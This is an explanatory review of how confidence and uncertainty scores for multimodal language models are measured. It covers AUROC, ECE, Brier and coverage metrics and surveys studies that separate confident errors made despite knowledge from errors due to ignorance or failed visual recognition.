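# Telling confident error from ignorance in multimodal models: uncertainty measures and their limits

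## What a multimodal model's confidence score is and how it is judged

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. Most research on the reliability of these models concerns visual question answering, in which the model gives a written answer to a written question about a picture. The model will answer nearly any question, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Answers are therefore given a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is probably right and low when it is probably wrong. An uncertainty score is the reverse, so a high score should mean that the answer is probably wrong.

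Suppose someone photographs a bridge and asks a model what year it opened. The model answers 1932, but the right year is 1937. The photograph may be too dark to identify the bridge, and a clearer one would fix the problem. Or the model may never have learned the date, and someone has to supply it. Or the model may give the right year on most attempts, and asking again would be enough. The user sees the same "1932", stated with the same assurance, in all three cases. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which concerns language models in general, similarly distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the input, which calls for declining to answer, from uncertainty that comes from what the model lacks, which calls for looking things up or further training. The usual calibration metrics don't separate the two.

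### From picture to answer

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on multimodal models, Vo (2026) divides the usual design into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers, called image tokens. In a common version of the design, a connecting layer converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) as a single sequence.

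Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current family of open models. Most of them divide an image into squares 16 pixels across and cap the number of tokens per image at between 70 and 1,120, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and converts 48-pixel squares into input for the language model with a single matrix multiplication. In both designs, the later steps have no access to a detail that is missing from the image tokens, however much the model learned in training.

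The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

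Temperature changes the probabilities behind a confidence score without changing anything the model has learned. In the bridge example, suppose that each year is one token and that only "1937" and "1932" are possible, with logits of 2 and 1. For the same picture, the probability of "1937" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.62 at 2, and 0.99995 at 0.1. Developers often generate answers at a low temperature to keep them stable, which pushes the probabilities of the chosen tokens towards 1. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared scores on twelve open models and found that token-level scores carried little signal at a temperature of 0.1. On short answers, they recovered much of that signal by running the model again at a temperature of 1 just to estimate uncertainty.

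Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because each one is conditional on everything already written. If the reasoning has already reached 1932, the token "1932" in the final line may have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer.

Outsiders cannot read token probabilities from some leading commercial models. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to leave out the temperature setting and any request for token log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic likewise tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2. Studies that need token probabilities therefore tend to use open models, often small or fairly old ones, so their results may not apply to the strongest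 systems.

A model's answer draws on knowledge in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on evidence in the image, which changes with every picture. If the model has learned the year the bridge opened, that year is stored in the weights, but the model has to work out from the photograph which bridge the user means. Vo places most of the world knowledge in the language model and treats the image tokens as evidence about the scene. This division is slightly too simple, since the image encoder has its own weights and recognising a bridge requires having learned what it looks like. It is still useful, because the final probability reflects both knowledge and evidence, and the number alone does not show which was lacking.

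Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, showed that uncertainty in models of that time varied with the evidence they were given. They asked about the habits of an animal or plant in a picture, added visual noise to the picture, and then supplied a written description one sentence at a time. Uncertainty was generally higher for noisier pictures, and each added sentence lowered it, although the models' weights never changed.

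### What it means for a score to track error

A confidence score can come from token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, a percentage that the model writes next to its answer, or the model's internal activity. Researchers grade all of these scores in much the same way. They ask the model many questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. Another model often marks free-form replies. Seifi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for this, so some of the errors in their results may be correct replies that GPT-4o marked wrong.

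The mark records only whether the answer was right, not whether the model had the knowledge needed to answer, which is tested separately. A confidence score can therefore do very well on every metric below and still fail to distinguish errors caused by ignorance from errors the model made despite having the knowledge.

A confidence score can track error in two senses. Discrimination means that the score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Calibration means that confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. A score can have either property without the other, and each has its own metrics.

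AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value of 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every right one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring positive scores does not change it.

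PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends only on the order of the answers, but it measures how well that order picks out one class, called the positive class. If errors are the positives and the list starts with the most uncertain answer, precision at any point is the share of answers so far that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. PR-AUC averages precision over the levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of positives rather than a fixed 0.5. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, the chance level is 0.2 when errors are the positives and 0.8 when right answers are. A PR-AUC of 0.8 is therefore far above chance in the first case and no better than chance in the second, so a reader has to know which class the researcher counted as positive and how common it was.

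The commonest calibration metric is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The formula works only for scores between 0 and 1, and many uncertainty scores are not on that scale. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) first rescales every score to that range, which is reasonable, but the ECE then depends partly on the choice of rescaling.

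The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values of this measure are better. It combines calibration and discrimination in a single number, which is convenient, but a poor value does not show which of the two is the problem.

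Coverage at a given risk is the measure closest to what a user cares about. The system answers only when its uncertainty is below some threshold and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and coverage at 10% risk is the largest share it can answer while keeping the risk at or below 10%. The model's accuracy limits coverage, so a weak model will have low coverage even if its uncertainty score ranks its answers perfectly. Seifi and colleagues point out that a perfect ranking would let the system answer every question it gets right, plus as many it gets wrong as the risk limit allows. Maximum coverage is therefore $a/(1-r)$ for accuracy $a$ and risk limit $r$ (and never more than 1). A model with 62% accuracy can reach at most 78% coverage at 20% risk.

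### Ten answers, two scores

An invented example shows how far these metrics can disagree. A model answers ten questions and gets eight right. The "flat" score gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. The "inflated" score gives 0.99 to seven of the right answers, 0.97 to the eighth, and 0.98 and 0.95 to the two wrong ones.

| Metric | Flat score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
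| PR-AUC, errors as positives (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.183 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.186 |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 0% | 70% |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 100% | 100% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since it is 80% for every answer and 80% of the answers are right. But it is useless for finding the two errors, because all ten answers have the same score. Its Brier score is $(8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2)/10 = 0.16$.

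For the inflated score, eight right and two wrong answers make sixteen pairs. All are ordered correctly except the pair with the wrong answer at 0.98 and the right one at 0.97, so AUROC is 15/16. When the answers are ranked from most to least uncertain, the errors come first and third, where precision is 1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83. All ten confidences fall in the top bin, with a mean of 0.983 against an accuracy of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.183. A system that answers only at 0.99 covers seven questions without an error. Lowering the threshold to 0.98 gives one error in eight answers, or 12.5%, which is over the 10% limit.

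The flat score does better on both ECE and the Brier score, even though it cannot be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Coverage at 20% risk is the same for the two confidence scores, because a model with 80% accuracy can answer every question without exceeding that limit, whichever score is used.

Real scores can also be well calibrated but poor at ranking errors, or the reverse. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested Qwen2-VL, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about food photographs, some of them blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. The two-billion-parameter version got about 90% right and stated a confidence near 0.9 almost every time. That stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. The average token probability of the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a better AUROC, 0.95. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026),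 a comparison on medical images, reports a score similar to the inflated one. This score, based on the probability of the chosen answer label, was among the best at ranking errors on eleven of twelve models but among the worst calibrated on several of them.

Bad calibration is the easier fault to repair. A rule fitted on questions with known answers can convert raw scores into more accurate probabilities without reversing their order. For the inflated score, such a rule might change 0.95 to 0, both 0.97 and 0.98 to 0.5, and 0.99 to 1. ECE then drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.05, though these results are optimistic because the rule is fitted and tested on the same ten answers. No such rule can help the flat score, which is the same for every answer. Seifi and colleagues fitted rules of this kind to most of the scores they compared. Afterwards, all of those scores had an ECE between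 0.11 and 0.13, as did a constant guess at the error rate, while the Brier score ranked them much as AUROC did. For finding errors, then, AUROC and coverage deserve more weight than ECE.

All of these numbers depend on the questions as well as the score. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about calibration. If the same model gets only half of a harder set of questions right, the flat score has an ECE of 0.3. AUROC will be higher on a test that mixes very easy questions with hopeless ones than on a test where all the questions are about equally hard.

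AUROC is also unreliable when there are few errors. Ferdous had about a hundred photographs for each type and strength of degradation, which leaves about ten errors at 90% accuracy. Where the model made no errors, AUROC is undefined. In the invented example, raising the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.98 to 0.995 lowers AUROC from 0.94 to 0.50 and coverage at 10% risk from 70% to zero. Among thousands of answers, one such error would barely change AUROC, but the system would still give that wrong answer at any threshold low enough for it to answer anything.

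## Knowledge and certainty as two separate questions

A model that lacks the knowledge needed to answer a question can still be highly confident, so a confidence of 0.995 in a wrong answer does not show why the model was wrong.

A certainty score measures how strongly a model favours one answer over the alternatives, so it can be high even when the model has not learned the answer. Suppose a user shows a model a clear photograph of an English village church and asks which saint the church is named after. The model may have learned nothing about this church, but so many English churches are named after St Mary that it could still give "St Mary" a probability of 0.9. Conversely, a model that reliably gives the right year for a bridge when the question is worded one way may be uncertain and get it wrong when the wording changes.

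In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort wrong answers, which they and many other researchers call hallucinations, by whether the model has the knowledge and whether its certainty was high. The table gives their name for each combination and an invented example question about an image. In every example, the photograph is clear and the model recognises what it shows.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
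|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | *Certainty misalignment.* Sydney Opera House: "What is the capital of this country?" The model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95, though it answers "Canberra" every time under a plainer prompt. | *Hesitation.* A bridge: "What year did it open?" The model answers "1932" with a probability of 0.4, though it gives the right year, 1937, every time under a plainer prompt. |
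| **Knowledge absent** | *Uninformed guess.* A village church: "Which saint is it named after?" The model answers "St Mary" with a probability of 0.9 and never comes up with the right saint, Botolph. | *Informed hedging.* A rare beetle: "Who first described this species?" The model answers "Fabricius" with a probability of 0.15, and further attempts give other wrong names. |

Both errors in the high-certainty column are confident errors, but they need different remedies. Rewording the question might get the model to answer "Canberra", whereas someone will have to look up St Botolph. A certainty score can at best separate the columns. The harder task is separating the rows, which requires a test of what the model knows.

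Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) drew the distinction between the rows before the grid existed. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, they separated errors due to missing knowledge from errors on questions that the same model answers correctly under similar prompts. They describe knowledge as a spectrum, from no association between a question and its answer to a strong one, and they studied only the two ends. To show that the distinction matters in practice, they added a sentence before the prompt asking for factual and precise answers. This repaired 9 to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors due to missing knowledge.

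### How HACK tests for knowledge

The experiments in both papers used three text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches.

For the knowledge test in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues showed each model three solved examples, asked the question and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The researchers took six right answers to mean that the model had the knowledge, and no right answers to mean that it lacked it. On TriviaQA, each model got all six right on about two thirds of the questions and none right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, the models got all six right on 31 to 35% and none right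 on 60 to 64%. The researchers dropped the 3 to 5% of questions that fell in between.

They then asked the known questions again, each preceded by one solved example and some new text. One set of prompts told the model to be accurate. Another asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. A third, with deliberate typing errors, described a weak student who needs only half marks to pass. A fourth imitated ordinary requests to a chatbot. They counted a wrong answer at this stage as an error despite knowledge. Such errors occurred on 4 to 6% of known questions in TriviaQA and 7 to 14% in Natural Questions. Some occurred even when the prompt called for accuracy. Llama, for example, changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

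The 2024 paper gives a higher maximum, 24% of known questions, because it included prompts seeded with false answers. The rates for the three prompt styles that both papers used are identical to the last decimal, so the later figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones. Some of the errors may also have little to do with the new text, since the knowledge test used three solved examples and the second round used one. In the researchers' own checks, removing all the examples changed about a fifth of the knowledge labels.

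Different models made largely different errors. Among questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, so labels made for one model are of little use for another.

### Steering as a check on the labels

A knowledge label based on answers alone could simply be wrong, so Simhi and colleagues looked for a second kind of evidence. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They averaged the activity at the last token of the answer, once over right answers ($F$) and once over wrong ones ($H$), and added the difference to the activity $E$ of a new example:

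$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

They applied this to 48 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, with $\alpha = 5$. Steering supplies no facts, so they think it can correct an error only if the model already contains the right answer.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, and 5 to 7% of those where the knowledge was supposedly absent. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7 to 23% and 2 to 7%. The gap was sometimes narrow, as for Gemma with the weak-student prompt, where the rates were 7.3% and 4.9%.

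This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that the model is ignorant in the second group. Steering failed on roughly four out of five errors even where the model had shown that it knew the answer, so a failure on a given question is little evidence of ignorance. And if steering works only where knowledge exists, as the check assumes, the repairs in the "absent" group are evidence that the model knew some of those answers too. On TriviaQA, steering repaired an average of about 17% of errors in the first group and 6% in the "absent" group. If knowledge were equally easy to bring out in both groups, the model would know the answers to about a third of the questions in the "absent" group. That is a crude estimate, since some repairs may be luck and the researchers computed a separate steering direction for each group.

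There is also a selection effect, which applies to the prompt-based repairs of 2024 too. A question counts as an error despite knowledge only if the model gets it right under the standard prompt and wrong under one particular alternative, so almost any further change has a fair chance of restoring the right answer.

### Certain errors despite knowledge

To measure certainty, Simhi and colleagues scored each answer by the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers agree in meaning. For each score, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. This threshold is strict because it classifies as many errors as reasonably possible as uncertain.

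Between 9 and 43% of the errors despite knowledge were above the certainty threshold. These are percentages of the errors despite knowledge, not of all errors or all questions. For the base version of Mistral, first-token probability classed 18% of these errors as certain on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, while semantic entropy classed 11% and 20% as certain. Multiplying these percentages by how often Mistral made such errors suggests that it was wrong and certain on between 0.5 and 4% of the questions it knew. This estimate is rough because this part of the study used a larger sample and stricter filtering. Certain error despite knowledge looks real but fairly rare, and its frequency depends heavily on the measure of certainty.

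High-certainty errors also recur across prompts more often than chance, so they are more than noise around a threshold. On Natural Questions, Mistral's high-certainty errors under two different prompts had an overlap of 0.41 when certainty was measured by first-token probability, against 0.14 for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning increased the certainty of errors. About 20% of the base model's errors despite knowledge had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had one of at least 0.9. A Gemma model three times the size showed similar certainty in its errors.

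The researchers propose a metric for these cases, the CM-Score, after "certainty misalignment":

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$C$ is the set of certain errors despite knowledge, and $M$ is the set of errors that a given method deals with, usually by declining to answer. Special prompts did worst on this score. Methods based on certainty did next worst, although they had looked good on errors in general. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's hidden states, did better. The low score of certainty-based methods follows partly from how $C$ is defined, since a method that declines when certainty is low will miss errors chosen for their high certainty. The metric is still useful because an average over all errors can hide this weakness.

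### Knowledge states in FAITH

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a four-way scheme that looks much the same. The researchers also worked with text-only models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and collected six answers to each question, with a different solved example each time. The model counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as "honest" if the semantic entropy of the six is zero, meaning that they all say the same thing. The researchers describe the four resulting states in words and use them to train the model to answer more accurately.

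"Consistent" would be a more accurate word for this than "honest". A model that identifies St Botolph's church as St Mary's six times would count as lacking knowledge but honest, whereas *HACK* classes the same behaviour as an uninformed guess with high certainty.

A more serious difference is that *FAITH* derives both axes from the same six answers. If one answer is right and all six mean the same thing, then all six are right. The state "has knowledge and is honest" therefore contains no errors, apart from those caused by quirks in answer matching, and the scheme has no category for a model that is certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. *HACK* can detect that case because it tests knowledge under one prompt and measures certainty under another.

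### Whether six wrong answers show ignorance

The whole lower row of the grid depends on reading six failures as missing knowledge, and that reading may be wrong. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives the right one-word answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Under the softmax formula, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, so the probability of the right answer drops to about 16%. Greedy decoding never produces it. The chance that one greedy attempt and five attempts at 0.5 all fail is then $0.845^5$, or about 43%, even though the model has a real tendency to give the right answer.

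Simhi and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by relabelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions with other temperatures, more attempts, longer answers and different solved examples. On average the labels agreed in 92 to 94% of cases, so temperature is probably a minor problem in practice. But none of these variations reworded the questions.

Wording matters a great deal, and so does context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two separate notions: a model can encode a fact without knowing it. With $g(q)$ for the share of right answers to a question $q$, the definitions are:

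$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

$E_f$ contains two tasks that put the model back in the setting where it probably learned the fact $f$, and one success is enough. In one of the tasks, the model continues a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions, and the model has to pass all of them. Two ask for the fact in the direction of the text, and two reverse it. For instance, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

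GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. All the questions were text. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data, so we should not expect near-complete encoding of obscure facts such as the dedication of a village church. Still, a wrong answer from a strong model is poor evidence that the model has not encoded the fact.

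Very small hints can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. On text questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third dataset, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers in 16 open models, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But the correct first token also narrows the possible answers. "Bot" rules out nearly every saint except Botolph, so a model could complete the name without ever having linked it to the church. The researchers accept that a correction alone doesn't prove that the model had encoded the fact. As further evidence, they report that the models answered most of the corrected questions without the hint when they sampled answers with reasoning.

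### Semantic illusion and confabulation

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by asking each question again with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings, none of which adds a hint. They call an error a semantic illusion if the right answer appears under any of these conditions. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If the right answer never appears, the error is labelled expressed uncertainty if at least one response includes an admission of uncertainty, and confabulation otherwise.

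In their tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on text questions, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with those based on all thirty. However, further attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the researchers treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach. The 30% of TriviaQA questions that got no right answer in *HACK* are likewise an upper bound on ignorance, probably a loose one because *HACK* did not reword the questions.

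The rule also errs in the other direction. If ten answers are equally plausible and the model picks one at random each time, it has a 65% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. Semantic illusions must therefore include some lucky guesses. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of the thirty rewordings and Llama on 13%, which is too low to indicate secure knowledge.

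Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed. A single admission of uncertainty under any condition is enough for the expressed-uncertainty label, so the labeling rule accounts for part of the shift. Even so, whether an ignorant model sounds sure evidently depends a lot on what the prompt allows.

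The same study gives fairly direct evidence that certainty and knowledge are separate. Without that instruction, seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed, on average, 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. They detected both kinds of error about equally well, although results varied widely between methods. Among the errors these methods flagged, attempts at repair corrected 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. The selection effect that weakens the steering check also applies here, but the difference is useful for deciding whether to reword a question or look up the answer.

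### Consistency without claims about knowledge

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) deliberately set aside whether a model knows the answer and record only whether its answer changes. They argue in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that an unstable answer does the same harm whether the model is guessing or failing to retrieve a fact. They study prompt multiplicity, where different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 text-only models, most of them now several years old, on multiple-choice questions.

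Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of the medical questions in Med-HALT correctly, and shuffling the answer options changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But its choice changed at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate but changed its choice on only 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, it chose tetracycline in every order, although the drug carries known risks in pregnancy.

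The researchers class a question as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same answer at least 80% of the time. A model that gives one answer on nine of ten versions and another on the tenth just passes, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. They call stable wrong answers "prompt-agnostic errors" and all unstable answers, right or wrong, "randomness". A model that gives ten different wrong answers is confabulating in Kim and colleagues' sense, but it would count as random here. Other researchers have used "confabulation" for that kind of random error, so the word needs a definition wherever it appears.

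Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detection methods track consistency, not correctness. They compared average detection scores for four methods on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6. These results support only the weaker claim that the methods track consistency more reliably than correctness. Because the tests used one average per model, they show whether a difference exists but not how well a score would pick out individual errors. The results still fit the left-hand column of the grid, because a stable wrong answer gives such methods little to detect.

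### What exists for images

No published study appears to have replicated *HACK* on multimodal models as of early December 2026. *HACK*'s percentages should not be applied to questions about images, where a model can also fail because it does not recognise what the image shows. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) addresses this possibility.

The closest counterpart is *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took questions that require knowledge about the thing in a picture and used a stronger model to remove unclear images and imprecise reference answers. They then sampled ten answers per question from LLaVA-1.5, a fairly old open model, at a high temperature, and counted a question as known if at least 70% of the answers were right. Their scheme also has four quadrants, but these are based on whether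 the model knows the answer and whether it answers or declines. The scheme has no certainty score, and the researchers did not try to induce errors on known questions.

Their results do contain an indirect sign of such errors. In the test set, 60% of the questions were known, but the 7-billion-parameter model, before any further training, answered only 45.8% of all questions correctly. It must therefore have failed on known questions that made up at least 14% of the test set, or nearly a quarter of the known questions. Some of these failures may be refusals, and a 70% threshold counts many questions as known even though the model often gets them wrong, so the figure is not comparable with the 3 to 14% in *HACK*.

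How much the threshold matters becomes clear if one applies each definition to the same case, a question that a model gets right on about a third of its attempts:

| Study | Rule for knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, 2025 | Present at 6 of 6 right, absent at 0 of 6 | Left out |
| Dong and colleagues | At least 1 of 6 right | Known |
| Kim and colleagues | Right under at least one condition | Accessible |
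| Song and colleagues | At least 70% of ten right | Unknown |
| Calderon and colleagues | More than half right on each of four questions | Not known, but possibly encoded |

Each of these rules suits a different purpose. A developer deciding whether more training data is needed should care whether the model encodes the answer, while a user who will ask once needs the model to give the right answer reliably. A statement such as "the model knew the answer in 60% of cases" means little without the rule used to decide what counts as knowing.

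All of the knowledge labels also require the right answer in advance. Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, giving "1932" seven times and "1937" three times. If the bridge opened in 1937, the majority answer is an error despite knowledge under the more generous rules. If it opened in 1935, the same ten answers show no knowledge. A user who has only the photograph cannot tell these cases apart by counting answers. Researchers can therefore use the labels to sort errors in a study, where they have the reference answers, but not to score answers in live use.

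A system can at most try to predict the label. Dong and colleagues trained a second model to predict the knowledge state from the question alone, using labels made with reference answers. On three sets of text questions, a Llama 3 8B model that received these predictions correctly answered 73.8% of the questions it knew, compared with 75.1% when it received states computed from six sampled answers. The second method can't be used in ordinary use because computing those states requires the correct answer to the question.

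## Failing to see, failing to recognise and failing to know

A question about an image often doesn't name the thing it asks about. To answer "What year did this bridge open?", a model has to make out the bridge in the photograph, recognise which bridge it is and recall the date. Any of these steps can fail. Questions in text-only studies such as *HACK* name their subject, so those studies test only recall.

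In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Khang Vo and colleagues describe a series of tests for locating the failure. In one example, they showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang. When they asked what country the complex was in, the model answered "In Beijing", and when they asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City. The model had failed to recognise the building, so it could not use whatever it had learned about Mukden Palace. If it had answered "China" to the first question, it would have been correct despite mistaking the building for the Forbidden City.

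Another photograph shows a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. The model placed it on the East Coast of North America, but answered "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was a pale tussock moth. The model seems to have recognised the insect and then made a mistake about where it lives.

### Four tests and five outcomes

The questions came from two collections. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, PopVQA, which has pictures of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The second has questions about plants and animals in photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings.

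Vo and colleagues dropped yes-or-no and either-or questions, along with every question that any of their models answered correctly when a white image replaced the picture. This left 4,863 of 6,300 PopVQA questions and 2,116 of 4,400 species questions. Accuracy on these is lower than it would be on the full collections because the filter removes questions that a model can guess.

They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

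1. **Recognition.** The researchers ask whether the picture shows the right entity, then ask the same about three wrong ones of the same general type, such as other insects. The model has to answer yes to the right name and no to all three wrong names. A model that answers at random passes one time in sixteen.
2. **Degradation.** If the model passes, the researchers blur the picture, add noise, compress it and lower its resolution, in four steps of increasing severity. They keep the first version in which the model no longer confirms the right name.
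3. **The original question.** The model answers the factual question about the undamaged picture, and a small text-only model compares its answer with the reference.
4. **The question with the name.** If the answer was wrong, the researchers ask again with the entity named, as in "What area is the pale tussock moth native to?" The picture stays in the prompt.

For each model, every question falls into one of five outcomes. The percentages below are ranges across the four models, calculated over all questions, not just errors.

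| Outcome | Test results | Species questions | PopVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails recognition | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Visual-evidence failure | Passes with the clean picture, fails with a degraded one | Left out (artificial) | Left out (artificial) |
| Success | Recognised, original question right | Up to 21% | Up to 35% |
| Unrecallable fact | Recognised, right only when the question gives the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
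| Unknown fact | Recognised, wrong both times | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The model made most of its errors after passing the recognition test. Naming the entity corrected between a sixth and just over a third of these errors, and the rest count as unknown facts.

The label "unknown fact" rests on only two wrong answers, which are weaker evidence of ignorance than the six that *HACK* required. Some reference answers are also exacting. The one for the height of a sweet cherry tree is "15-32 metres", and a grader could easily reject a reasonable answer that gives a different range. The shares of unknown facts are therefore best read as upper bounds on ignorance. The researchers say that all five labels summarise behaviour under their tests and do not establish what caused an error or whether the model encodes the fact.

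### Predicting the outcome before the model answers

These tests require knowing the right answer and the entity's name in advance, so Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict each test's result from the model's hidden states after it has processed the picture and question but before it has written anything. Some probes use the hidden state at the last image token, and others use the hidden states of the last eight prompt tokens.

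For comparison, the researchers ran ten standard uncertainty measures on the finished answers, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer. The table gives the best probe and the best uncertainty measure for each decision, as PR-AUC multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. The figures for the uncertainty measures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best measure separately for each model.

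| Decision | Positive class | Best probe | Best uncertainty measure | Chance, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | Recognised, judging by the chance level | 86.7 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or degraded picture? | Not stated | 97.0 | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| If it recognises the entity, is the answer right? | Right answers | 62.7 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact? | Not stated | 53.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 |

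The probe predicts right answers far better than the uncertainty measures do, scoring 62.7 against 31.4, but much of that difference probably comes from training, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the uncertainty measures did not. A classifier trained on the answer's token probabilities reached 53.6, and one that also used attention patterns reached 56.2. The token probabilities evidently contained a signal that the untrained measures did not capture. Hidden states still have an advantage, but it is only 6.5 points over the better of these two classifiers.

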